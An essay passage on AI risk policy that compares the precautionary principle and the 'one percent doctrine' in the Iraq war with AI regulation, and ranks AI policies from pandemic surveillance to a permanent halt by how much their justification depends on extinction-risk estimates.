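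Someone who has already decided to act as if a threat is certain has no use for new information, even when it would be easy to get. The Soufan Center's *The Value of an Analytic Imagination* similarly criticizes this kind of thinking for using up time and resources that analysts could spend on estimating how likely various threats are.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), Suskind says Cheney applied the same reasoning to Saddam Hussein. Stern and Wiener argue that the Bush administration's 2002 security strategy and the invasion of Iraq applied the precautionary principle to terrorism. The United States and Britain put the burden on Iraq to prove that it had no weapons of mass destruction, much as a strong precautionary rule would make an AI company prove that its model was safe.

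US intelligence agencies had wrongly judged that Iraq had the weapons, so leaders who believed them weren't acting on a 1 percent chance. That makes the war an imperfect test of the one percent doctrine, but it illustrates Stern and Wiener's main point, that a policy designed to avoid missing real threats will usually lead to more action against threats that aren't real. They recommend comparing all the risks a measure would reduce with all those it would increase.

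They also note that the political right tended to support precaution against terrorism but oppose it against environmental risks, while the left did the reverse. People may likewise favour precaution about AI mainly because they already dislike the companies building it, or oppose such precaution because they dislike regulation.

### Which AI policies depend on the estimate

A policy is worth its cost if the risk is higher than

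cost ÷ (loss × share of the risk the policy removes).

Benefits unrelated to AI reduce the cost. Few people have put numbers into this formula for real AI policies, so the following order is a judgment.

| Policy | How far it depends on the size of the estimate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic surveillance, emergency plans | little | Useful in other disasters, or cheap |
| Research and tests of dangerous abilities | somewhat | Worth most when a result could change a decision |
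| Holding back a new model during tests | moderately | Reversible, but the cost grows with time |
| Limits on releasing open models | heavily | Large costs to users, but a release is irreversible |
| A treaty to slow AI development | very heavily | High cost, and works only if countries comply |
| A permanent halt | most of all | Gives up nearly all the benefits of more advanced AI |

How useful a test is depends more on how responsive the estimate is to new evidence than on the estimate's size. For example, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan plan to check regularly whether AI can do open-ended research. The results would be useful to a government whose estimate is close to the level at which it would change its policy. A government that would restrict AI at a 6 percent risk of extinction, and is sure the risk is between 20 and 40 percent, has little reason to wait for them.

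Anthropic held back its Mythos model in 2026, which kept open the option of releasing it later. The value of that option depends on what the company or the government does during the delay. If nobody runs tests that could change the decision, the delay only postpones the model's benefits and any harm it would have done. A competitor may also release a similar model in the meantime.

Limits on open models are harder to judge. A developer can't take a model back once people have downloaded it, which is a reason to test before release even when the risk is small. But the relevant probability is the chance that the particular model will cause a disaster, and a general p(doom) is a poor guide to that. Someone who shares Hubinger's worry about later systems but not present ones could oppose limits on today's open models but want them for later ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to restricting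 people for reasons they can reasonably reject also applies more strongly to these limits than to a pandemic warning system.

According to Gowers, Tsimerman thinks an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety, at least in the short term, than better mathematical theory. The value of a treaty depends on both the size of the risk and how well the treaty works. If a treaty costing 60 units removed only half the risk because some countries cheated, it would be justified only if the estimated risk were above 12 percent, so an estimate of 10 percent would no longer be enough.

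Governments could start negotiating a treaty, and work out how to check compliance, before they agree on the size of the risk. This costs far less than slowing development and would let them act quickly later. But it helps little if they can't finish the treaty between a clear warning and the disaster. Someone who expects AI to improve itself within a few months might therefore want the treaty in force before the evidence is good.

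A permanent halt takes the highest probability of extinction to justify, because it gives up the benefits of more advanced AI for good. If giving them up were a loss of 300 units, extinction were a loss of 1,000, and a halt removed the whole risk, a halt would be justified only if the probability were above 30 percent. Irving's estimate of about 50 percent would justify it, but Hinton's 10 to 20 percent would not. The threshold would be lower for someone who counts all the people who would have lived in later centuries, because extinction would then be a loss of much more than 1,000 units. Two people who agree on the probability and on their confidence in it can therefore still disagree about a halt.
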